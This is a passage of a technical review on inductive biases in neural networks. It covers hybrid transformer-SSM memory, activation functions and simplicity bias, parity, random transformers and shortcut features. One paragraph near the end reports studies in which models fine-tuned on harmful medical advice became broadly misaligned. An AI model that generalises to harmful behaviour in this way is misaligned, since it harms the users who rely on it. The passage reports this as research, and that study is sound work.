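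Attention seems to do most of the exact recall in hybrids. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval and shrank the state dimension of the recurrent layers from 64 to 8, with little loss of performance. But the recurrent layers can determine what attention retrieves. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. In Qwen3.5-9B, they replaced the output of one block of recurrent layers with its output from a prompt about a different word. The model then gave the other word's partner in 97% to 99% of cases, although the question in the prompt had not changed.

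Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found a division that matters more for behaviour. They had two hybrids process a context, then erased either the attention store or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items with only the attention store, and none with only the recurrent state. When the context contained an instruction such as "Answer only in French", they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the attention store. Models with only the attention store could name the language they were supposed to use but answered in English.

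Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in a condition absent from its training, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention store from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the attention store and the language came from the recurrent state. This doesn't conflict with the finding that recurrent layers help with retrieval, since the models still processed the question normally and could build a query from it.

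These hybrids learned to rely on the recurrent state for instructions. Their design does not require this, because the attention store contained the instruction too.

### Written steps and external storage

A system that runs a network many times may be able to solve problems that the network can't solve in one pass. In the cup example, a transformer can write down the coin's position after each swap: 3, then 5, then 2. At each step, attention only has to look up the last position and the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a number of written steps proportional to the input's length is enough for problems of this kind, while a number that grows only with the logarithm of that length probably isn't. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the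 number of steps. These results prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Written steps help a fixed-state model less, because everything it writes must pass through the same state before the model can use it. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that written steps make recurrent networks more powerful but still leave them unable to look up arbitrary items in a long enough text. Adding either a command to search the network's own context or a single transformer layer at the end removes this limit. With either addition and written steps, recurrent networks can in principle solve every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

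Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) showed in *To Infinity and Beyond* that a fixed-state model that may use a tool only once remains limited on tasks whose answers keep getting longer, because it still has to hold everything it needs for the rest of its answer in its state. The limit disappears if the model can go back to an external memory as often as necessary. They trained Mamba on additions of up to five digits, with worked examples of moving a pointer through an external memory, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The training examples were specific to the task, so the model didn't have to discover how to use the memory.

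Memory limits therefore differ from the greyscale camera. A text that no longer fits into a network's state may still exist in a file that the system can read again, whereas running a greyscale network repeatedly will not recover the colour of an apple.

### Deciding what to keep before the question arrives

If a network has a fixed state, it matters whether the document or the question comes first. When the document comes first, a causal transformer keeps an entry for every token, so it can select the relevant ones later. A network with a fixed state has to select while it is still processing the document, so what it treats as salient is partly settled before it reaches the question. If the document contains more than the state can hold, the architecture makes some loss unavoidable, and training determines what gets lost.

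Jelassi and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of a task in which the model had to find a short sequence of tokens in a longer string and output what came next. When the sequence to look for came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, Mamba generalised perfectly to longer strings, since it could store the short sequence and ignore everything that didn't match.

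But putting the question first doesn't always help. Yarden and colleagues tested two pretrained Mamba models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on phone books, giving the name to look up at the start. The models only had to retain one ten-digit number, yet accuracy fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

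The gates were the cause. When Yarden and colleagues increased the gate values for the ten digits of the right number, accuracy became nearly perfect, so the state had enough room. But a gate depends only on the current token's representation in that layer, and information about the question takes several layers to reach that representation. Without the added word, a linear decoder could fully distinguish the right entry from the others only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected the difference several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that mattered most for storing the number had already updated their states.

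Jelassi and colleagues trained their small models on the lookup task itself, whereas these large ones had trained mostly to predict ordinary text, so training is a plausible cause. *Birdie* (2024) also suggests that next-token prediction teaches state-space models to use their states poorly, and proposes other training objectives. Yarden and colleagues consider this possible but suggest that the design may also be at fault. A gate that received information about the whole context, not just the current token, might identify the right entry in time.

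## Activation functions and the preference for simple functions

Each unit of a network passes its weighted sum through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; GELU is a smoother variant. The choice of activation function affects how complicated a network's rules tend to be. In the fruit sorter, for example, it could determine whether the border between apples and other fruit is smooth or jagged.

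### Measuring what random networks compute

A network with random weights already computes a function, though rarely a useful one. Researchers can find out which functions a design favours by drawing random weights many times and examining the functions that result. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) did this with small fully connected networks that take two numbers and return one. They plotted each network's output over a 64 × 64 grid as a greyscale picture, in which simple functions appear as smooth shading and complex ones look like television static.

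To put a number on this, they broke each picture down into waves of different frequencies and averaged the frequencies, weighted by the strength of each wave:

complexity = Σ (strength × frequency) ÷ Σ strength

A function with a wave of strength 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of strength 1 at frequency 5 scores (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. With the strengths swapped, it scores 4. A second measure uses polynomials instead of waves.

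The third measure is compressibility. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm reads a sequence from left to right and adds an entry to a dictionary whenever it reaches a string it has not stored. Ten zeros need only four entries (0, 00, 000 and 0000), whereas 3805917264 needs ten. The three measures agreed closely.

### Parts that raise or lower complexity

Nearly every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely matched weights, which random draws almost never produce. With three other activation functions (the S-shaped TanH, a bell curve and a sine wave), complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

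A single unit shows why weight size matters less for ReLU. Multiplying all its weights and its constant by 5 changes the sum z to 5z. ReLU's output is then five times what it was but keeps the same shape, while sin(5z) goes up and down five times as often as sin(z).

Other parts of the design also had an effect:

| Part of the design | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| Residual connections | Keep it low at any depth |
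| Layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's numbers to mean 0 and variance 1) | Lowers it and removes the influence of weight size |
| More units per layer | None |
| Multiplying activations together, as gates and attention do | Raises it |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. It fitted its training points perfectly, but its predictions everywhere else looked random, as we would expect from Mitchell's argument about learners without inductive bias.

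They then tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with random weights. They gave it one random token, let it add the most probable next token 100 times, and averaged the compressibility of 1,000 texts generated this way. The standard design produced fairly repetitive sequences, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* had already reported. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while replacing it with TanH or sine made them more complex. Transformers therefore seem to get their preference for simplicity from the same parts as the small networks, although attention favors complexity.

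### Is gradient descent responsible?

Many researchers had attributed the simplicity of trained networks to gradient descent, but two earlier studies also looked at networks with random weights. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2018 that random ReLU networks with yes-or-no outputs favour compressible functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues reported a year later that such networks favour functions that give the same answer to most inputs. Both groups argued that the probability of random weights producing a given function acts like a Bayesian prior, and gave preliminary evidence that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to that probability.

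*Neural Redshift* extended this to more designs and measures, and showed that the preference can be changed. It also reinterpreted an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random and kept only the networks that happened to fit the training data. Those networks did well on new data without gradient descent. Teney and colleagues could not reproduce this result with their network that favours no frequency, so the success must have depended on the networks' design.

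A rival explanation concerns the order in which networks learn. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, argue that networks first use simple statistics, such as the average brightness of each pixel, then correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later more complicated patterns. In one test, they altered pictures so that each pixel's values followed the distribution of another class. A dog picture altered to match the pixel values of goldfish pictures still looks like a dog to people, but image networks tended to assign such pictures to the other class between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, most strongly around step 512. Language models went through a similar phase, in which they did well on artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens.

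The two accounts are compatible, since one describes which functions are common among networks with random weights and the other describes the path training takes. They may share a cause. Belrose and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that an untrained network's loss does not bend too sharply as the input changes. This is plausible for a ReLU-like network but much less so for one with large weights and sine activations. An architecture that makes the assumption true also helps determine the order of learning.

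*Neural Redshift* gives some evidence that the initial preference carries over into training. The task was to add several numbers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by M and determine whether the remainder was at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the correct answer switches as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted the training examples and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions when the inputs to those functions were suitably scaled.

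In another test, they trained ReLU networks on a detailed picture and then shuffled the weights within each layer, after which the networks again computed simple functions. When they trained a ReLU network first on rapidly varying data and then on smoother data, the rapid variation eventually disappeared from its output. The network's simplicity therefore did not depend on starting from a simple function.

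### Searching for better activation functions

If the preference for simplicity comes from the design, changing the design should help where simple functions are wrong. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by searching automatically for activation functions. Each candidate was a line through about 50 movable points. An inner loop trained a network's weights for a fixed candidate, and an outer loop then moved the points to reduce the error on examples not used in that training. After the search, they froze the activation function and trained new networks from scratch, so these networks differed from the ReLU networks only in their activation function.

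For image classification, the search gained almost nothing. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at something very close to GELU, which suggests that researchers had already found a good choice by trial and error. The gains were larger when the network had to predict the number of the class on a continuous scale, a task that needs sharper transitions:

| Accuracy (%) | ReLU | Activation learned for that dataset |
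|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 42.9 | 54.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.1 | 22.6 |

These gains did not carry over reliably to other datasets. The function learned on house numbers reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 61.0%, and one learned on all four datasets together was only 0.4 points better than ReLU on average.

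On 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity prices, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, which make abrupt yes-or-no splits. Learned activation functions closed the gap. But the best level of complexity varied by dataset, and ReLU did quite well where a simple function was enough.

The largest gains came on 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, while networks using one activation function that had been learned across all 22 tasks averaged 61.5%. When the task was to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 27, learning was about ten times faster. Some of the new networks got worse on test examples as training continued, which did not happen with ReLU. In another experiment, changing the activation function changed which half of a two-part image a network relied on, though after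 long training networks mostly relied on the simpler half.

This is strong evidence that the architecture can change which solution a network learns, because the data and the training method stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that complexity is the reason, because on house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. The search must have changed something else as well. The learned functions also contain information from data, as do the CNN designs selected for their similarity to the brain.

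In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar search to small transformers, replacing both GELU and the softmax in attention. The new designs learned some algorithmic tasks in a third to a half as many training steps. But few of the gains transferred between tasks, and many of the designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not made for. On English text and computer code, the improvements were small but transferred better. Standard transformers thus seem to be a reasonable compromise for language, though not the best possible design.

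### Parity: when every bit matters

A task can also be hard because its answer depends on every part of the input. In the parity task, the goal is to decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. The string 1011 has three, so the answer is no, and flipping any one of its four bits changes the answer to yes.

The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. Three functions of three bits show how much it can vary:

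| Question | Lowest sensitivity | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones even? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Is the first bit a one? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For strings of n bits, the average is n for parity, grows roughly with √n for the majority question and stays at 1 for the first bit. Transformers learn the last two easily but have trouble with parity, especially on strings longer than those in training, while older recurrent networks do not have this trouble. Circuits of fixed depth can compute parity if they have gates that take a majority vote, so the limit that stops transformers from tracking a coin under five cups does not explain their trouble with parity. Researchers have even written down weights that make a transformer compute parity.

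*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why training seldom finds such weights. If attention spreads evenly over 100 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.01. To change its answer, the network must magnify that difference, which layer normalisation can do by dividing by a very small number. But if the divisor is 0.001, adding 0.001 to it halves the result, so a tiny change in the weights can ruin the solution.

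They prove that this fragility is unavoidable for parity on long inputs. With answers coded as +1 and −1, even a tiny random change to the weights of a wide transformer shifts its output by an average squared distance of at least about 1, so the changed network does no better than one that always answers 0. Solutions to parity are therefore isolated points among the possible weights, and gradient descent is unlikely to reach them.

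In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, networks that learned parity were more fragile on longer strings. Networks that learned the other functions were far less fragile, and their fragility hardly grew with length. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on random yes-or-no functions of ten bits, giving them the answers for only some of the strings. On the remaining strings, the transformers' answers were less sensitive than the true ones, so the preference also affects how a network answers inputs it wasn't trained on.

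Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. For 1011, a model can record after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd, giving yes, yes, no, yes. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. When transformers worked this way, fragility remained low for strings of around 300 bits.

The theorem applies to very long inputs and to transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the solutions, not the training process. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthen the result for random weights in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that, on long enough inputs, almost every random transformer has some strings where flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings. Only about 63% of all yes-or-no functions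 have even one such string, so the result does not simply reflect how common these functions are.

Their proof also rules out recognising the first bit on long enough inputs, yet transformers learn that task reliably at ordinary lengths. A proof about unlimited length can therefore be a poor guide to what transformers learn at practical lengths. The same study finds a hard limit for transformers whose layer normalisation adds a small constant to prevent division by zero. If such a transformer must keep a fixed margin of confidence, then whatever its weights, it fails on long enough inputs for every function whose answer depends on the input at all. At moderate lengths, the difficulty with parity looks more like a strong default preference than a hard limit, since Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute it on 25 bits.

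### Training only the embeddings

Random transformers can still do useful things despite a preference for simple functions. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the two middle layers of a transformer at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which are tables that turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers, and the table that turns the final list into a prediction. Training could change how the network received its input and how its output was read, but not the computation in between.

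| Accuracy (%) | Frozen layers, 1,024 numbers per token | Frozen layers, 16 numbers per token | Fully trained, 16 numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders (modulo 199) | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding the value that followed an earlier marker | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100 | 87.3 | 100 |

The wide frozen network solved all four tasks. In the marker task, its attention heads showed much the same pattern as those in fully trained models. One head linked each value to its marker, and another used the question to find the right value.

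The network still relied on learning to solve these tasks, because trained embeddings can hold a good deal of information. For addition, the tables for the 199 numbers alone contain about 400,000 adjustable values. The parentheses task is a cleaner case because it has only four tokens. With the position table frozen, the network still reached 100% accuracy by adjusting 8,192 values.

Width mattered a great deal in Zhong and Andreas's experiments, although it had no effect on complexity in *Neural Redshift*. This is probably because a wider network contains more random computations that the embeddings can use, even if a typical one is no more complex. Zhong and Andreas found that successful embeddings confined the network's activity to a few directions in which it already performed the required computation. When they trained only the output table, the network solved just 0.4% of new additions,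 so it performed the useful computation only when the input was suitably encoded.

Frozen layers were much worse at storing arbitrary facts. On a table of random associations between numbers, a frozen network with 128 numbers per token memorised 4.5% of the entries, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. The frozen network stored about a seventh as much even per trained parameter. Frozen transformers trained on children's stories could write grammatical sentences, but the sentences made little sense.

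*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) leaves the embeddings random too. It proves that a suitable prompt can make such a transformer reproduce a standard statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known examples, weighted by their similarity to the new case. An untrained transformer's default behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what its random layers can compute, because a different encoding or prompt can produce functions that random sampling would almost never find.

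## Which feature a network uses when several would do

In the fruit sorter's training images, every apple is both red and round, so either feature gives the right answer. Researchers have built image sets in which different features work equally well, to find out which one a network favours after training and whether tests on the untrained network could have predicted it.

### Colour, shape and texture in pairs

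Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was the easiest feature to decode from untrained image networks, followed by shape and then texture. They also trained such networks on pictures in which two of these features always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so that shape and colour identified the seven classes equally well and texture was no help.

After this training, a linear decoder could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less well. In two layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to decode after training, and texture became harder to decode from one layer. In ResNet-50, too, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Training had strengthened the feature that was easier to decode at the start and sometimes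 weakened the other, although both perfectly predicted the label.

A network doesn't necessarily use every feature a decoder can read from it, so Hermann and Lampinen tested directly which features a network relies on, in a simpler setting. A small fully connected network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. A weighted sum of the first 16 was enough to extract an easy feature. The harder feature, in the other 16, required an exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The harder feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%.

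Once the easy feature matched the label in 80% of the examples, the network relied on it more than on the harder feature, even though the harder one predicted the label better. The network could learn the harder feature, since it relied on that feature when the easy one was nearly useless. The easy feature was also easier to decode before training.

### Four cues and three architectures

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared different types of network on the same tie. Their pictures show one object on a black background, and its colour, shape, size and orientation all indicate the class. With only colour and shape, the design looks like this:

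| | Triangle | Square | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | class 1 | not in training | not in training |
| Green | not in training | class 2 | not in training |
| Blue | not in training | not in training | class 3 |

After training, the researchers test the network on all nine combinations. A network that uses only colour assigns the whole first row to class 1. Its answers are 100% correct when scored by colour, but only 33.3% correct (three of the nine combinations) when scored by shape, the same as guessing.

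A fully connected network, a small CNN called ResNet20 and a vision transformer were each trained ten times. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for shape, size and orientation, so they had apparently ignored those cues altogether. ResNet20 picked up a little of each, size most and orientation least. When colour no longer indicated the class, size became the dominant cue.

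The three architectures also showed the same biases on photographs of faces, favouring ethnicity over gender and gender over age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used something the researchers hadn't labelled. Scimeca and colleagues warn that a network may use a person's ethnicity as a shortcut simply because it is easy to learn.

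### Does colour have a shorter description?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and earlier theoretical work gives an approximate upper limit on the probability of drawing a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

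Here a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the limit by a factor of 1,024. If rules based on colour have shorter descriptions, many more weight settings should implement them, and training should be more likely to end at one of those settings.

Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training set.

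| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The order matches ResNet20's preferences. In this test, colour needed only about a fifteenth as many weights as shape, although "red" and "round" are each one word in English. The results of a second experiment fit the order less closely. The researchers took networks that relied on a particular cue, disturbed their weights and retrained them. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation gradually switched to colour as the disturbance grew, but reliance on shape survived larger disturbances than reliance on size.

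These counts measure how efficiently a ResNet represents each cue, so they can't show that the ranking is independent of architecture. The formula also gives only an upper limit on how common a function is, so a function with a short description isn't necessarily common.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a related prediction on transformers trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Random errors have no short description, since a model has to memorise each one separately, while a consistent false rule can be as short as the true one. Krestnikov measured

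share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible false answers)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main comparison, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, so they had no preference for the truth. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter.

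This fits the account, but if description length matters by degrees, the share should also rise with the number of constants a false rule requires. Krestnikov trained models on false rules that required storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, and at 86 million parameters the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. Krestnikov concludes that the experiments were motivated by compression but did not establish it as the mechanism. The task involves contradictory answers rather than two features that agree, so the result doesn't refute the explanation for colour. But it makes description length look unreliable as a general predictor of what a network will learn.

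### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how useful a feature is from how easy it is to extract. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it indicates the correct label by itself:

ρ = P(label = sign of the feature)

A feature's availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers had no universal measure of availability, but they could raise it by multiplying the feature's contribution to the input, or lower it by first passing the feature through random nonlinear layers.

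Each input in their main experiments was a list of 100 numbers that combined two features. A "core" feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and a "shortcut" feature was less predictive but more available. Since both carried some information, the best possible classifier used both. The researchers therefore defined

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − optimal classifier's reliance on it

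A network with hidden layers could prefer the shortcut feature even when it predicted the label less well than the core feature. For example, the bias was clear when the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 and it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or TanH units was enough to produce one.

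If someone multiplies a feature by 64, a linear network can compensate by dividing the corresponding weight by 64. A ReLU network could do the same in its first layer, so the bias must come from the solutions that training tends to find, not from a limit on what the network can compute.

Size had a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and made one object larger. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object even when it was less predictive. In another test, the network classified birds photographed against land or water. Making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped the network recognise the birds.

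### The neural tangent kernel

To explain why nonlinear networks differ from linear ones, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a gradient step on one example changes the output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

k(x, x′) = Σ (slope of f(x) × slope of f(x′))

The sum runs over all the weights, and each slope is the rate at which the output f changes as one weight increases. A step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x if k is positive, and lowers it if k is negative.

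For a single linear unit, the slope for each weight is just the input number it multiplies. Suppose the fruit sorter receives colour as 4 for red and −4 for anything else, and shape as 1 for round and −1 for anything else. Here is how a training step on a red apple, with inputs (4, 1), affects two other fruits:

| Fruit | Input | Kernel with the red apple |
|---|---|---|
| Red chilli | (4, −1) | 16 − 1 = 15 |
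| Green apple | (−4, 1) | −16 + 1 = −15 |

A step that moves the red apple towards "apple" therefore moves the red chilli the same way and the green apple the opposite way. If colour and shape had the same scale, both kernel values would be 0.

The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error across the examples that shrink independently of one another, and its eigenvalues λ determine how fast. With a squared-error loss, a fixed kernel and small steps, the error remaining after time t is

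remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. If the training set consists of the red apple, red chilli, green apple and yellow banana, the pattern that follows colour has an eigenvalue of 64 and the one that follows shape has an eigenvalue of 4. By the time training has halved an error that follows shape, it has halved an error that follows colour sixteen times.

In most networks, the kernel changes as the weights change. But in an extremely wide network, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays almost the same throughout training, and the randomness of the initial weights averages out. The architecture then determines the kernel, and the architecture and the inputs together determine the eigenvalues. Labels and rewards affect neither, so in such a network the preference for colour would exist before anyone applied a reward.

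Hermann and colleagues calculated how the learned function responds to rescaling a feature. In a linear network, their kernel has only one eigenvalue above zero, so rescaling can stretch the function but can't change its shape. A ReLU network has two, and the function is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

availability × μ

where μ increases with predictivity. It is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 1.04 for 0.85. According to this formula, the weaker feature gains the upper hand once it is about 1.24 times as available as the stronger one.

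### How far the proof reaches

The proof assumes that the network has only two layers and is extremely wide, and that the examples within each class hardly vary. It also uses a simpler quadratic approximation in place of the exact ReLU kernel. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the exact kernel is 0.318 and the approximation gives 0.265.

The predicted difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative. For a 10% change in scale, a ninth-order term contains the factor 0.1⁹, or one billionth, so the theorem supports the direction of the bias but doesn't explain why it was so large in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of depth.

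The contrast with linear networks also depends on the data. The linear fruit sorter above would rely mostly on colour if it started with all its weights at zero and trained only on red apples and yellow bananas, because no training example would require it to correct for the difference in scale. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the two features sometimes disagreed, so a linear network could learn to correct for scale.

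Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found another way for linear networks to favour a shortcut. They considered data that form clusters of different sizes, such as many waterbirds over water and a few over land. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the fully trained network gives the feature that identifies a cluster a weight of

πm ÷ (σ² + πm²)

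where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average variance within clusters. If m and σ² are both 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If σ² is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The effect therefore nearly disappears when the examples within each cluster hardly vary, as Hermann and colleagues assumed. Lim and colleagues call that assumption "somewhat risky" because real data are more scattered.

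The effect of cluster size doesn't contradict the earlier result. Hermann and colleagues defined bias as relying on a feature more than an optimal classifier would, and the unequal weights give the lowest average error on the training data.

Lim and colleagues also estimated availability in a pretrained ResNet-18 by measuring how well labels aligned with the kernel's leading eigenvectors. On photographs of birds and celebrities, shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct ones. But the researchers had picked the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's answers, so this was not an independent prediction of what the network would learn.

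### Ties in language models

More than one grammatical rule can also fit the examples a language model learns from. English speakers turn "The dog has eaten" into a question by moving "has", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary, gives the same result. For "The dog that is barking has eaten", English speakers still move "has", but the simpler rule moves "is" and produces "Is the dog that barking has eaten?"

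*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 small transformers trained on data that fitted both rules. All learned the training examples perfectly. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, some models moved the first auxiliary and others moved the correct one.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared transformers with three and six layers, trained on data in which 90% of the examples favored the correct one of two rules. The three-layer models scored around 70% and did not apply either rule consistently. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so depth made the models more consistent without fully determining which rule they followed.

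Models that process video can sometimes answer from the wording of the question alone. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised one model's text-only accuracy on a video test by 17.0 points, while its accuracy with the video stayed the same. The model had apparently come to rely on the wording for some of the information it previously took from the video. On another dataset, fine-tuning also increased how much the video helped, so a shortcut doesn't always replace the intended feature.

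Training data can also fit more than one broad pattern of behaviour. A model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found the general solution "measurably more stable and more efficient". Anna and Ed, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, got models to learn the narrow behaviour by adding a penalty for changes in other domains. However, these models had already been pretrained, and the pretraining text may have made the general solution easier to find.

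*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025) describes a way to change which feature a network uses without changing its architecture. During fine-tuning, the method removes the internal directions associated with an unwanted concept. In a task where models had to answer one of two multiple-choice questions and ignore the other, it led to the intended behaviour in 10 of 16 cases. The successes are what one would expect if the network's preference were a default, though the six failures suggest it can be hard to change.

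### Would another architecture choose differently?

Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that the preference exists before training, but Scimeca and colleagues found that three very different architectures relied most on the same cue. If all three rely on colour, the cause is unlikely to be convolution, attention or any other difference between them. Scimeca and colleagues suggest a "common denominator" in the cues themselves, while Hermann and colleagues point to nonlinear networks in general. On either explanation, replacing a CNN with a transformer would do little to make a system rely on shape.

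Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour, shape and texture only from untrained CNNs, so their results don't establish the same ranking for untrained transformers or fully connected networks.

Some later experiments did find differences between architectures. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report colour, shape and texture at once. CNNs without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though both learned colour fastest. When each image contained three objects and the questions were about how they compared, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The researchers measured how much of the networks' internal activity each feature accounted for, so the results don't show which feature a network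 would use when several would do.

Transformers may have a stronger preference for simple functions than some other nonlinear networks. Peters, Deng and colleagues (*Trapped by simplicity*, 2026) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, on strings of bits with some bits flipped at random. When the task was to find the majority among a few relevant bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. But when a simpler, wrong rule fit the noisy data about as well as the right one, the transformers tended to learn the wrong one. Adding a loss term based on sensitivity could prevent this. LSTMs also failed to learn many functions from noisy data, but not because they preferred simple ones.

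*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) varied the predictivity and availability of features for small transformers and fully connected networks. Each feature was the parity of half the bits in a string, so longer strings made it less available. The transformers did better with unreliable features, and the fully connected networks did better with long strings. The comparison is uneven because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters.

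When two features competed, the architectures behaved much more alike. With at least 80,000 training examples, both learned to use the better feature in every combination Paren tried. Availability evidently doesn't always override predictivity when a network has enough examples in which the features disagree.

The preference for colour may come largely from how images represent it. In Scimeca and colleagues' pictures, the total amounts of red, green and blue are enough to identify the object's colour, even if someone shuffles all the pixels. The number of bright pixels is also a good indication of its size. Shape and orientation depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a network has to combine information from different positions. This would explain why such different architectures agree. It would also make the input format more important than the choice between convolution and attention,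 so using a greyscale camera would change the balance between colour and shape more reliably than switching from one architecture to the other.

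## Initial weights and data as rival sources of the same preferences

Very different architectures can rely on the same feature, as Scimeca and colleagues found with colour. A preference that seems to belong to one architecture might also appear in another if training starts from suitable weights or uses suitable data.

### Learning the initial weights

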